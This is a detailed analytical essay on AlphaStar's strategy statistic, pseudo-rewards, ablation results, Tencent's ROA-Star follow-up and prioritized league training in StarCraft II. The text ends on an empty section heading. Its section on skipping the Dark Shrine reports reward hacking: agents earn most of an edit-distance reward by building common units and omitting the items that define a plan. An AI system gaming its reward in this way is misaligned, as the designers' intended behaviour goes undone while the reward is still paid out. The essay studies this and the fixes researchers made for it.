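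This would reintroduce timing into training, although z contains no timing information. The two void ray openings on Spawning Tool reach their first void ray 57 seconds apart. An agent that follows the faster one at the pace of the slower one would be one item short for those 57 seconds, or about 150 decisions, and would lose a little reward at each decision. Because the agent cannot tell from z whether its human was fast or slow, the best it can do is build promptly under every z, which is good general practice but does not match a particular player's timing. Liu worked from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, not its training system, so DeepMind may have given the reward differently.

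Liu also describes the second part of the statistic as unit counts, while DeepMind's definition records only what was present. Under Hamming distance, this difference would matter less than it seems. If the human made two void rays, an agent with three and an agent with fifteen would each differ from z in one entry.

Each type of pseudo-reward is active with a probability of 25%. How many types there are depends on how DeepMind divided the cumulative statistics. With one type for each distance there are two. If units and buildings, effects, and upgrades each have their own, there are four. If the draws are independent, the chance that none is active is 0.75 multiplied by itself once for each type:

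| Types of pseudo-reward | No type active | Exactly one active | All active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 4 | 32% | 42% | 0.4% |

With a separate draw for each type of pseudo-reward, the agent would earn nothing extra for following z in a third to a half of games, and it would almost never face all four types at once. A single draw for all types together would raise the share of games without any pseudo-reward to 75%.

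The effect of this rule depends on whether the network's input shows which rewards are active. If z looks the same either way, the policy has to behave identically in both kinds of game. A reward that is active a quarter of the time then has the same average effect as a permanent reward with a quarter of the weight, and switching it on and off would only add noise. If DeepMind instead blanked out z, or the relevant part of it, whenever the reward was off, the network could learn to follow the plan when there is one and otherwise do whatever wins.

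The main text of the *Nature* paper fits the second reading better. It describes games in which the agent receives a z and a reward for following it, and others in which it is free to choose its own strategy. The 25% rule appears only in the methods section, where its description doesn't mention the input. The difference matters because, on the second reading, reinforcement learning trains the unconditional policy directly in a large share of the games.

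### Separate value functions

AlphaStar has a separate value function and a separate loss for each pseudo-reward, so that the game result and each pseudo-reward are compared with their own expected values. Suppose the agent receives a void ray plan under which games end at −0.4 on average, and its build order usually finishes 5 changes away from z. If it gets within 2 changes but loses (−1), the result is 0.6 worse than expected and the build order is 3 changes better.

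With a weight of 0.1 on the build order, the two add up to −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, and training makes the agent's choices in this game less likely. With a weight of 0.3, the sum is −0.6 + 0.9 = +0.3, and training reinforces the same choices even though the agent lost. The weight therefore determines how much of its chance of winning the agent will give up to follow the strategy, in this example for one correct building.

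A single value function could predict the sum of all rewards, but its target would change whenever a pseudo-reward switched on or off. It would also combine a reward that the agent largely settles in the first few minutes with one that can change until the end of the game. Separate functions let training ignore a prediction in games where its reward is inactive. They can also take different shapes. In the mini-AlphaStar code, Liu and colleagues pass the raw output b through the formula (2/π) arctan(πb/2), which keeps every estimate between −1 and 1. That range suits the result of a game, but an edit distance over 20 slots can reach 20 unless rescaled.

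### The statistic as a goal

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal as an input, and its reward depends on that goal. A robot arm, for instance, might receive the coordinates of a point and a reward for reaching it. In 2015 Tom Schaul, Dan Horgan, Karol Gregor and David Silver of DeepMind introduced universal value function approximators. An ordinary value function V(s) takes only the state s and serves one fixed goal. Theirs, V(s, g), also takes the goal g, so one network covers many goals and can make reasonable estimates for new goals that resemble those it trained on. Schaul, Horgan and Silver later worked on AlphaStar.

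AlphaStar needs this kind of generalisation because most statistics occur only once in the human data. The value functions for the pseudo-rewards closely match the 2015 scheme. Building a void ray moves the agent closer to its target if z includes void rays and further away if it does not, so a value function that did not receive z would predict these rewards poorly.

The reward for winning is +1 whatever the strategy statistics z are. The rules, the opponent and the preference for some randomness don't depend on z either. The value function for the result uses z only to estimate the likely outcome of a game with that plan. A purely goal-conditioned agent would have no reason to do anything except reach its goal, but AlphaStar always has the second goal of winning, which can conflict with following z. Because z contains no information about which goal should take priority, that depends on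 the weights given to the two goals, which are the same however good or bad the plan is.

Vinyals and colleagues compare the use of z to research that learns reward functions from human preferences, in which people judge samples of an agent's behaviour and a network learns to predict their judgements. AlphaStar's method is simpler. Instead of human judgements, it uses a fixed formula that compares its games with an example. This is practical for the billions of steps in AlphaStar's training, but the reward can only be as good as the two distances it is based on.

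### What each use of human data added

DeepMind measured the value of human data in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system one at a time. To keep the experiment manageable, DeepMind used only one map, Kairos Junction, and one matchup, Protoss against Protoss. The league contained main agents but no exploiters. Each agent played half its games against itself and half against past versions, with those that were harder to beat chosen more often.

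Training stopped after 10^10 steps, which would take about 2.3 days at the 50,000 steps per second that DeepMind reports for one agent's learner in the full league. The full league trained for 44 days.

DeepMind then rated each version over 11,000 games against a set of test agents, including the 17 fixed-strategy agents and 40 early Protoss agents from the full league. On this scale, the Elite opponent has a rating of 603 and the easiest built-in opponent in the comparison has 418.

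| Version | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | |
| Supervised policy, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 787 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the supervised policy | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the supervised policy | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, with the strategy statistic | 1,540 | 140 |

Without human data, the agent ended up far below the easiest built-in opponent, which is consistent with DeepMind's failure to learn from scratch in 2017. More surprisingly, 10^10 steps of reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the rating of the network that had only imitated human play. Adding the penalty, which kept the agent near human play, raised the rating by another 380 points with the same amount of training. The unrestrained agent probably lost strategies about as fast as it improved others,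 although the ratings alone cannot confirm this.

The strategy statistic added 140 Elo points. Under the Elo formula printed in the *Nature* paper, that is a 59% win rate against the version without it. The paper's approximation with the normal distribution gives 64%, and the usual chess formula, which has 10 where the printed one has e, gives 69%.

Another result in the same paper supports the chess formula. The supervised policy is rated 333 points above the Elite opponent, which implies a win rate of 70% by the printed formula and 87% by the chess formula. In direct games, the supervised Protoss network beat that opponent 87% of the time even before fine-tuning. One match-up isn't conclusive, because a rating summarises results against many opponents, but the rating gain from the statistic probably corresponds to a win rate closer to 69% than to 59%. By the chess formula, the gain from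 the penalty corresponds to a win rate of about 90%.

In another ablation, measured on the same scale, Vinyals and colleagues doubled the number of actions the agent could take per minute, and its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411. With no limit, the rating fell to 1,392, a drop about as large as the gain from the statistic. They suggest that the agent may have spent its training refining how it controlled units instead of learning diverse strategies. If so, the two results have a common cause, since reinforcement learning tends to refine what the agent already does unless something keeps it trying other plans.

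### What the 140 points leave open

The last row of the ablation changes several things at once. The network receives a summary of a plan, which could help by itself by letting the value functions predict results more accurately. The agent also earns pseudo-rewards during the game, long before the result, and these teach it sound human openings. Any reward for competent building might have had some of the same effect. The sampled statistics also make the agent play many different plans, and its self-play opponent is a copy that does the same, so each agent practises against a wider range of attacks.

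If most of the gain in playing strength comes from giving the policy z as an input, training with z but no pseudo-rewards should gain nearly as much. If most of it comes from rewarding competent building, training with one good z throughout should be nearly as effective. If most of it comes from variety, the gain should depend on how many different statistics DeepMind sampled. The *Nature* paper doesn't report results for any of these versions.

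DeepMind added the statistic z after the penalty, so the 140-point gain measures what z adds to an agent that already has the penalty. Both z and the penalty preserve human strategies, and if their effects partly overlap, z would have shown a larger gain without the penalty.

The choice of opponents may have slightly increased the measured gain from the strategy statistic. The 17 fixed-strategy agents had each trained with one hand-picked human strategy, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. An agent that had practised human openings, and had met them in self-play, was well prepared for these opponents. This is a reasonable test for a program that will play people, but the gain could be different against opponents with more unusual strategies.

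Each rating is based on 11,000 games, which reduces its chance error to a few points. The paper gives only one rating per version, so it is unclear how much the ratings would vary if DeepMind trained the same version again. An unlucky training run probably doesn't explain a gap of 380 points, but it is harder to rule out for a gap of 140.

Elo is calculated only from wins, draws and losses, so the 140-point gain does not show whether z controlled how the agents played. An agent could have gained those points by following z exactly, or by learning a great deal from varied practice and then ignoring z in its test games. Vinyals and colleagues do not state whether the agents in this test received a z or played unconditionally.

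### Whether the human data helped or held the agent back

Vinyals and colleagues describe their use of human data as critical for good performance with reinforcement learning. The ablation supports this for human data as a whole, which raised the score from 149 to 1,540 points. The support is weaker for the statistic z, which was useful but added 140 points to an agent that already reached 1,400 with the other two uses of human data.

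Liu and colleagues see AlphaStar's heavy use of human data as a weakness because they think it makes the agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. In a more detailed version of the argument, Liu identifies three uses of human data: the initial imitation, the reward for following z, and the penalty for leaving the supervised policy. He accepts that the z reward improves learning and that the penalty makes training more stable, but objects that they reward the agent for resembling a human player and penalize it for trying something else. He adds that build orders and unit statistics may matter little outside StarCraft, which would make the method less informative about reinforcement learning in general.

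Liu draws an analogy to Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them and beat it. He considers a StarCraft agent trained without human data the ideal, and one that uses human games only for the initial imitation a reasonable target.

The analogy with Go is limited because random play teaches a beginner program almost nothing in StarCraft. Two Go players who place stones at random still finish the game with a winner, which gives the program a useful signal from its first game, whereas two StarCraft players who act at random hardly ever destroy every enemy building. AlphaGo Zero could also search through future positions before every move, which AlphaStar does not do. Learning from scratch reached a rating of 149 in 10^10 steps, but we can't infer from this what rating the same agent would reach after a hundred times as many.

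The ablation is also some evidence against the claim that the constraints hold the agent back. If the penalty mainly blocked good new strategies, the agent should have been stronger without it, but it was 380 points weaker. Liu could reply that 2.3 days of training is too short to show the benefits of exploration, and that may be right. Gradually relaxing the penalty and the pseudo-rewards late in a long run would test this, but DeepMind did not publish such an experiment.

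Liu's own evidence comes from 90 replays of AlphaStar's games against people, in which he found the play monotonous. In most of the Protoss games, the agent used adepts and oracles, two units suited to raiding workers. In 93.3% of the games he counted for Zerg, it built a second base and then attacked with ravagers, which bombard from a distance. This is a fair observation about the unconditional policy, but it does not show that imitation caused the monotony. Human players at this level use many openings, so an agent that copied them too faithfully should have shown more variety. Liu himself attributes the monotony to league training, which optimizes for a single best response to a mixture of opponents.

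Results at Tencent are consistent with this. Han and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaStar's league, starting from their supervised Zerg agent, with about one thirtieth of DeepMind's capacity for processing training data. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a zergling rush or a roach push, and the whole league produced few types of units. Han's team suspects that the agents explored too little. Starting from human data had not kept the play varied, and the agents had abandoned most of what the humans did.

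Liu and DeepMind also want different things from the agent. Liu hopes for strategies that no human has found, while DeepMind says it used human data partly to make the agent robust against the strategies people are likely to choose. David Choi of DeepMind argues in his thesis that strategies an agent develops without contact with humans may be useless against them. An agent trained to play well against humans should know their common openings, even if it never finds new ones. The pseudo-rewards serve this purpose because they reward only plans that some human has played. An agent can still discover a new opening, but only in games where it has no z to match, or by accepting a lower pseudo-reward in exchange for more wins.

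## How closely agents followed the strategy they were given

The pseudo-rewards gave AlphaStar's agents an incentive to follow a human plan, but that doesn't show that they followed it. Vinyals and colleagues report how strong the agents were and which units they built, but not how often an agent whose statistic contained void rays went on to build them. The supplement is unlikely to include this, since the paper lists its contents as pseudocode, details of the network, the games AlphaStar played online and the raw data from those matches. AlphaStar played online without a statistic, so there is no plan to compare with what it built in those games.

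The published unit counts can't replace the missing measurement of how closely agents followed the sampled statistics (z), because the counts are averages over many games. If half of the sampled statistics contain void rays, an agent that builds them in exactly those games will make as many on average as one that ignores z and builds them in a random half of its games. Only a comparison of each game with its own z would distinguish the two. The counts show that the mix of units changed much faster among the exploiters than among the main agents, which were given the statistics. But a main agent would have a steady average whether it followed hundreds of different human plans or ignored them all and kept building the same army.

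### Agents trained on a single strategy

The best evidence that z could control play comes from the 17 fixed-strategy agents, each trained with a single hand-picked statistic. The training used only main agents, not exploiters. The paper gives no reason for leaving out exploiters, but doing so probably helped keep the agents on their plans, since an exploiter that learned to easily beat a cannon rush would have given the cannon-rushing agent a strong incentive to do something else.

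DeepMind kept these agents out of the league and used them to test whether the main agents could cope with strategies they had not trained against. Each test was 160 games, and a side had to win more than 80 to count as the winner.

As training went on, the main agents beat a growing share of the 17 fixed-strategy agents, according to the paper's main text and the vertical axis of the published graph, which is labeled "Validation strategies beaten (%)". The graph's caption reverses the two sides by describing the curve as the share of fixed-strategy agents that beat the main agents. It adds that the curve rose steadily, which would mean that the main agents got worse. The preprint by Vinyals and colleagues has the same caption. David Choi of DeepMind reprinted it in the 2020 thesis without the sentence about a steady rise, but kept the reversed wording.

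The curve is a coarse measure because a main agent that wins 81 games against the cannon rusher counts the same as one that wins all 160. An exactly even match would also pass the threshold about 47% of the time by luck. The curve measures the main agents, not the fixed-strategy agents. The paper describes the fixed-strategy agents as trained to follow specific human strategies but shows no build orders from their games. If all 17 had drifted towards the same style of play, the test would have been nearly worthless, so DeepMind presumably looked at how they played.

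Tencent reimplemented AlphaStar and published more about the result. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes this reimplementation, for Protoss against Protoss, and an improved system built from it, ROA-Star. To test the main agents, the researchers trained four opponents without exploiters, each given one fixed strategy statistic. The table shows how often two main agents beat these opponents after five days of training. One was the reimplemented AlphaStar, and the other also had a network that estimated the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and a reward for scouting.

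| Opponent's fixed strategy | Reimplemented AlphaStar | With opponent prediction and scouting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Void ray attack | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Shrine hidden outside its own base | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers that can teleport short distances | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors, which fire explosive charges | 48% | 58% |

An agent that keeps to one plan can therefore be strong. The stalker agent won about 78% of its games against the reimplemented AlphaStar.

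The four opponents also seem to have played differently from one another. Huang and colleagues plotted the prediction network's internal summary of the opponent over 150 games against each of four opponents, apparently the same ones. At thirty seconds the summaries were indistinguishable because all four opponents had only workers. At three minutes they still overlapped because the opponents had similar early units, although they had chosen different technology. By the sixth minute the summaries formed separate groups. The main agent with the prediction network also changed its buildings to suit the opponent. It started with a robotics facility more often against the stalkers, and it built more forges and photon cannons, which can detect invisible units, against the dark templars. Four agents that had all drifted to the same strategy would not have produced these differences, but the results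 don't show how closely each agent matched its own z.

Fixed-strategy agents are also weaker evidence that z controls play than a trained agent that changes its play whenever z changes. When z is the same in every game, it carries no information about the current game. The supervised policy probably responds to z at the start of training, but training can then build the plan into the weights. The trained cannon rusher might well keep rushing with cannons if it were given a void ray statistic, but neither DeepMind nor Tencent reports trying this. The fixed-strategy agents show that training with one plan can produce an agent that specialises in it. A main agent has a harder task because one network has to store all the plans and use z to select one.

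### Execution deviation

Tencent's work also supplies the best evidence that main agents departed from their statistics. Huang and colleagues warn that a main agent's play is not guaranteed to match the z it receives, so a z with a low win rate may describe a strong plan that the agent can't carry out. During training they therefore keep running averages of the main agent's win rate with each z and of its execution deviation, which is the edit distance between the build order in z and the one the agent carried out.

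Huang and colleagues' main agent drew its statistics from a set of 193. To build the set, they started with 120,938 human games from players rated above 4,100, grouped the build orders by edit distance, and took equal numbers from each group. This made unusual plans much more common in the set than in human play. DeepMind drew its statistics at random from human data, so its agents probably received fewer plans that were hard to follow.

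The paper shows the two averages only as small histograms in a diagram, without numbers, so it is unclear whether the main agent usually missed two of 20 items or ten of them. The problem was serious enough, however, for Tencent to set up special training for the 15% of statistics with the highest deviation, about 29 of the 193.

Even a published average would be hard to interpret without a baseline, because human openings have a lot in common. The paper's appendix prints seven Protoss build orders that Tencent chose for their high deviation. The lists leave out workers and pylons, so in this system the 20 slots extend well past the opening buildings. Six of the seven begin with the same five items: a gateway, two assimilators, another gateway and a cybernetics core. Two of them share their first ten. An agent that ignored z and always used a common opening would match a quarter of most lists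 and half of some.

A fair test would measure each game's distance from its own z and from a z drawn at random from the other games. If the two distances are equal, z has no control over the build order, even if both are small. The difference between them would measure that control, but only for the opening, because execution deviation does not include the cumulative statistics.

### Skipping the Dark Shrine

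According to Huang and colleagues, when statistics have high deviation, agents easily exploit the edit-distance reward by building the common military units in z and skipping the critical items. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

One of the seven build orders shows how this can happen. It has 20 items:

1. a gateway, two assimilators, a second gateway and a cybernetics core (slots 1 to 5);
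2. a twilight council, a building that unlocks further technology (slot 6);
3. four adepts (slots 7 to 10);
4. a Dark Shrine (slot 11);
5. a third gateway, a nexus for a second base, and a shield battery (slots 12 to 14);
6. two dark templars (slots 15 and 16);
7. a robotics facility and three stalkers (slots 17 to 20).

The plan depends on dark templars, invisible soldiers that can destroy an opponent who can't detect them. A player needs a Dark Shrine to train them, and the shrine has no other use.

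Suppose the agent follows the list but trains a stalker in slot 11 instead of building the Dark Shrine. After 14 items, its edit distance from z is 1. Without the shrine it can't train the dark templars in slots 15 and 16, so it makes two more stalkers. It finishes at distance 3 from z, with 17 of the 20 items right. If the reward falls in proportion to the distance, the agent gets 85% of the maximum for building an ordinary stalker army and a twilight council it hardly needs.

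Building the dark shrine would at first reduce the distance by only 1, the same as building a stalker or an assimilator. It would also delay the rest of the army and bring no benefit until the agent had learned to use dark templars well. The pseudo-reward was supposed to help the agent through this stage, but it gives the least support to the items that need it most, because common items are easy to get right under any plan and the rare ones that define a plan are usually few.

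Execution deviation is also an edit distance, so it has the same weakness, and a low deviation doesn't prove that the agent carried out the plan. It is more useful for finding plans that the agent follows badly than for confirming that it follows a plan well.

### Reward up to the first mistake

Huang and colleagues made two changes for the agents that train on neglected plans. They replaced the edit distance with a reward for each correct item up to the first mistake, and ignored everything after it. With the Dark Shrine list, the two methods compare as follows:

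| What the agent builds | Edit distance from z | Items that earn the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stalkers instead of the Dark Shrine and both dark templars | 3 | 10 |
| The Dark Shrine, but stalkers instead of both dark templars | 2 | 14 |
| The Dark Shrine and one dark templar, then a stalker | 1 | 15 |
| The whole list | 0 | 20 |

Under the new reward, building the shrine is worth four items instead of one, because the agent also gets credit for the gateway, nexus and shield battery it was going to build anyway. The second dark templar is worth five. The agent can no longer make up for a missing shrine with more stalkers.

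A reward can only reinforce what the agent has already tried, however. If the policy gives the Dark Shrine a probability of 0.001 when its turn comes, the agent will hardly ever build one and will hardly ever receive the larger reward. The second change is therefore an extra term in the training loss, which Huang and colleagues call the strategy-guided loss:

L = −Σᵢ eᵢ log π(aᵢ | s, z).

The sum runs over all the actions that construct something. The value eᵢ is 1 for the action that builds the first item the agent got wrong and 0 for the others, so only one term remains. If the agent builds the Dark Shrine with probability 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and at 0.5 it is about 0.7. Training lowers the loss by raising this probability directly, even if the agent has never built a shrine. This resembles imitation learning, with the next item in z in place of a human's recorded action. The loss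 isn't applied to actions unrelated to production, such as moving and attacking, so that it doesn't interfere with learning to fight.

Huang and colleagues compare combining the reward and the loss to Go-Explore, an algorithm that first returns to a promising situation and then explores from there. The reward trains the agent to reach slot 10 reliably, and the loss trains it to try slot 11. Once the agent builds the shrine, its first mistake moves to slot 15, and the loss starts training it to build a dark templar.

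The disadvantage is that the new reward penalizes even sensible changes. If the agent adds one photon cannon in slot 7 to survive an early attack, it gets no reward for the next 14 items, even if it builds all of them. With the edit distance, it would lose only a little. The stricter reward would suit a main agent poorly, since a main agent has to beat every kind of opponent. Tencent kept the edit distance for its main agent and used the stricter reward only for some of its exploiters.

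### What the stricter reward achieved

Huang and colleagues measured the effect item by item. The execution precision of the 20th item, for example, is the share of games in which the agent gets it right, counting only games in which it got the first 19 right. They trained agents on six of the neglected build orders with each method and compared the precision of the last item:

| Build order | AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards | First-mistake reward and strategy-guided loss |
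|---|---|---|
| Early forge, photon cannons, then void rays | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stalkers and disruptors | 0 | 0.69 |
| Many adepts, then sentries | 0 | 0.80 |
| Dark Shrine and dark templars | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stalkers with one oracle | 0 | 0.60 |
| Stalkers, two oracles and an immortal | 0 | 0.67 |

The contrast is large and the same in all six cases, but the zeros don't mean that the agents with AlphaStar's rewards ignored their plans. An agent that makes stalkers instead of a Dark Shrine matches 17 of the 20 items but still scores 0 on the last one, because it never gets the first 19 right. The comparison favours the new method because the new reward is given for an unbroken run of correct items, which is also what the precision measures. Comparing edit distances, or the share of games with a Dark Shrine, would have been fairer.

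Each score in the right-hand column is also conditional on all the earlier items being correct, so an agent can score well on most items and still rarely complete the whole list. By the end of this training, every item in the six lists had a precision of at least about 0.5. If the first 19 items each had a precision of 0.95 and the last had 0.5, the agent would complete the whole list in only 19% of its games. Losing a few items to an opponent's attacks may be unavoidable, so even a well-trained agent would probably not get close to 100%.

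Each agent trained for 4 × 10⁸ steps, about ten hours at Tencent's speed of 11,000 steps per second. The zeros therefore show what AlphaStar's rewards achieve in ten hours on plans that Tencent chose because the main agent followed them badly. They provide little evidence about the other 85% of the set, where deviation was lower, or about a much longer run. Each agent also trained on one statistic, like DeepMind's fixed-strategy agents, so the experiment shows that the network can learn an unusual plan but doesn't show that one network can switch between 193 of them.

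### Evidence from other open-source agents

Two other projects that built on AlphaStar's methods have released their agents, but neither has published a measurement like this. Han and colleagues, citing DeepMind's paper, state that changing the statistic controls the policy's strategic diversity, but they do not report how often their own agent followed the build order it was given.

The statistics may have controlled the agent only weakly in at least some of Han and colleagues' training runs. The main agent in their copy of AlphaStar's league received human statistics but still settled on one of two early attacks. It could not have done so in the games where it was given statistics if it had followed a varied set of human plans. However, Han and colleagues do not separate these games from those without statistics, so their description may refer mainly to the latter.

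DI-star is an open-source platform for training StarCraft II agents, with several finished Zerg agents to download. Its README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes four of them by the strategies they favour:

- Abathur favours mutalisks, which are flying raiders.
- Brakk favours a rush with zerglings and banelings.
- Dehaka favours roaches and ravagers.
- Zagara favours a roach rush.

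These are four separate networks, so a user chooses a strategy by choosing a file. The README doesn't explain how the preferences arose or how consistent they are. Like DeepMind's fixed-strategy agents, each network has a characteristic style, and neither set of agents shows whether an input can change the style of a single network.

### Three reasons for leaving a plan

An agent may depart from its strategy statistic because it can't carry out the plan, because it received no reward for following the statistic in that game, or because it wins more often when it ignores the statistic. Any of these could produce the same build order, but they have different remedies.

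Tencent's experiment makes it less likely that agents neglected some plans because they were unable to carry them out. The same kind of network, starting from the same supervised policy, learned the six neglected plans in ten hours once the reward and the loss changed, so the network was large enough and the limit on its actions loose enough. A main agent gets less practice with each plan, however. ROA-Star's main agent trained for 4.42 × 10¹⁰ steps and received a z in 90% of its games. Spread evenly over 193 statistics, that is about 2 × 10⁸ steps for each, half of what the specialised agents had. Practice with one plan also helps with similar ones, but few plans include a rare building such as the Dark Shrine. An opponent can also make a plan impossible by destroying the buildings it depends on, and execution deviation counts that as a departure too.

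Missing rewards are a likely cause of AlphaStar's departures from the given strategy, since each pseudo-reward was active in only a quarter of games. They are a less likely cause in ROA-Star, where some statistics still had high deviation even though Huang and colleagues mention switching off the pseudo-rewards only when the agent has no z. ROA-Star's agent deviated because it earned most of its reward without the critical items, so a small reward for building a Dark Shrine, for example, had little effect on whether it built one.

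The hardest cause to confirm is that an agent departs from its strategy because doing so improves its odds of winning. The reward for winning applies in every game, and an agent that drops a bad plan is doing what DeepMind most wanted from it. Tencent's running averages of deviation and win rate for each statistic provide some evidence. If a statistic has a high deviation and a high win rate, the agent is probably winning by playing something else. If both are low, the agent is following a plan that doesn't work for it. A high deviation with a low win rate suggests that the agent is trying to follow the plan and failing. The paper doesn't report how many statistics fall into each group.

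The experiment with the new reward also doesn't show whether agents were unable to follow their plans or abandoned them to win. The strategy-guided loss raises the probability of a Dark Shrine whether or not it helps to win, and the paper gives no win rates for the agents in that test. If they followed their plans more closely but lost more games, the main agent may have had good reason to abandon those plans. Huang and colleagues also trained an agent on a seventh plan, a hidden stargate, with the first-mistake reward but without the loss. That version can help show whether the agent lacked an incentive or never tried the right building, but it covers only one plan and doesn't measure the effect on win rate.

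A more direct test would raise the weight of the pseudo-rewards late in training and record both averages for each statistic. If the deviation stayed high, the agent either could not follow the plan or had never discovered the missing step. If the deviation and the win rate both fell, the agent had been departing from the plan in order to win. If the deviation fell and the win rate held, the original pseudo-rewards had been too weak.

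## How league training used the strategy input

Whether an agent follows its strategy statistic depends partly on its opponents. If a main agent never faces an opponent that can beat an army of stalkers, it has little reason to build void rays, even when its statistic includes them. DeepMind's league determined which opponents each agent faced, and apparently only the main agents received the statistic.

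### Why self-play goes in circles

In plain self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version. In AlphaStar's variant, the latest agents of the three races play one another. Because the opponent improves along with the agent, the agent always has something to learn. Programs have mastered chess and Go in much this way. But Vinyals and colleagues warn that self-play can cycle forever through strategies where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

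Suppose StarCraft had only three plans. A rush beats an early second base, early defences beat a rush, and an early second base beats early defences because it brings in more money while the other player spends on gun towers. An agent that trains against copies of itself and starts by rushing learns to defend, because its copy also rushes. Once both defend, the agent learns to expand, and once both expand, the rush wins again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth plays exactly like the first. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan, in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019), compares this to walking endlessly around a rock-paper-scissors loop.

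Self-play also makes the agent forget. While both sides expand, neither practises against a rush, so the agent gets worse at stopping one.

Fictitious self-play, which goes back to a method that George Brown published in 1951, trains the agent against all its past versions with equal probability. If the only past version is a rusher, the best reply is to defend. If the past versions are one rusher and one defender, defending is still best because it beats the rusher and ties with the defender, while expanding beats the defender but loses to the rusher. Expanding becomes the better reply only when defenders clearly outnumber rushers. The agent therefore changes plans more and more slowly, and the three plans' shares of its past approach one third each. That mixture is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no plan can win against it more often than it loses.

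### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play wastes games. An agent in a large league beats most of the old players almost every time, and another easy win teaches it very little. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to how the agent does against them. If agent A is learning, the probability that it meets the frozen player B is

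f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where x_B is A's current chance of beating B and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The function f sets the priorities, and DeepMind used two versions:

- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that beat A most often;
- f_var(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents at about A's own level.

The table shows what happens with four frozen opponents and p = 2:

| A's chance of beating the opponent | Fictitious self-play | PFSP with f_hard | PFSP with f_var |
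|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% | 8% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 22% | 42% |
| 10% | 25% | 70% | 15% |

The default was f_hard. It matters most in a large league, where uniform sampling would rarely select any one dangerous opponent. Suppose a main agent beats 899 players 95% of the time and a new cannon rusher 10% of the time. Uniform sampling would give the cannon rusher 0.1% of the games, and the agent could keep a high average win rate without learning to stop it. PFSP gives the cannon rusher 26% of the games with p = 2, but 2% with p = 1. The paper's main text describes probabilities proportional to each opponent's win rate, which corresponds to p = 1, while its methods section doesn't give a value for p. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of an open-source reinforcement learning library that reimplements the league, uses p = 2.

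The f_hard weighting can also match an agent with opponents it has no chance of beating, and an agent that loses every game gets the same reward of −1 whatever it does. DeepMind used f_var for agents in this position, mainly exploiters at the start of their training and main agents that were struggling.

DeepMind compared four ways of choosing opponents in the same simplified setting as the test of human data. It rated each resulting agent, and as a measure of forgetting it also recorded the agent's win rate against whichever past version gave it the most trouble, averaged over training:

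| Opponents | Elo | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Fictitious self-play only | 1,143 | about 70% |

The self-play agent's rating was almost as high as that of the agent trained with the mixture. But on average some earlier version of the self-play agent could beat it more than half the time, though it had presumably beaten many of those versions when they were new. Agents trained only against past versions forgot less but learned more slowly. The agent trained with the mixture learned about as fast as the self-play agent and forgot as little as the others.

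The mixture's rating of 1,540 matches that of the agent with the strategy statistic z in the test of human data, so the two are probably the same agent, and the other three agents in this comparison probably trained with z as well. If so, sampling human plans did not by itself stop a self-play agent from forgetting. The agent may have kept building many kinds of army but forgotten how to beat some of them, because carrying out a plan and beating it are different skills.

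### Three types of agent

The full league mixed self-play and PFSP in different proportions for different agents. It also added frozen copies of each agent as new players, and some agents sometimes restarted from the supervised policy.

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the supervised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | Never |
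| Main exploiter | Main agents, current or past | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps | 25% of the time |

At DeepMind's rate of 50,000 steps per second, a main agent adds a copy of itself to the league about every 11 hours. Its "forgotten" players are older main agents that it can no longer beat. The 15% share of games is a regular check for old weaknesses. When there is nothing to check, those games go to self-play, which then makes up half the total. DI-engine's version first looks for past main exploiters that still beat the main agent, then for older copies that the main agent no longer beats reliably. If it finds neither, it uses self-play.

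A main exploiter's only task is to beat the current main agents. Right after a reset, it is only as good as the supervised policy, and a main agent with weeks of training beats it nearly every time. It therefore plays some of its games against older copies of the main agents, chosen with f_var, until it is strong enough to learn from the current ones. In the paper, this rule applies half of the time when the exploiter's chance of winning is below 20%. DeepMind's released pseudocode seems to differ slightly. A developer who was rebuilding the league for another game posted code based on that pseudocode in *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, on the forum of the software library Ray. In that code, the rule applies whenever the exploiter's chance of winning is below 10%.

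A main exploiter keeps its weights for at most 22 hours at full speed. A league exploiter has a one in four chance of a reset each time it adds a copy, so it lasts for four copies on average, or up to about 44 hours. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. These strategies can be unsound in other ways, and because main exploiters never train against league exploiters, a league exploiter doesn't have to defend itself against a specialist.

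The developer on the Ray forum also points out that each game trains only the agent it was arranged for. In a game arranged for a main exploiter against a main agent, only the exploiter learns. In the developer's first attempt, both sides learned, and the main agent's training collapsed. It played many games against exploiters that had fallen behind, and it increasingly adopted poor strategies that beat them but left it open to stronger opponents. This happened in a different game with many draws, but the reason would apply to StarCraft too. The percentages in the table therefore cover all the games a main agent learns from, however many games the exploiters play against it.

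### Which agents received the statistic

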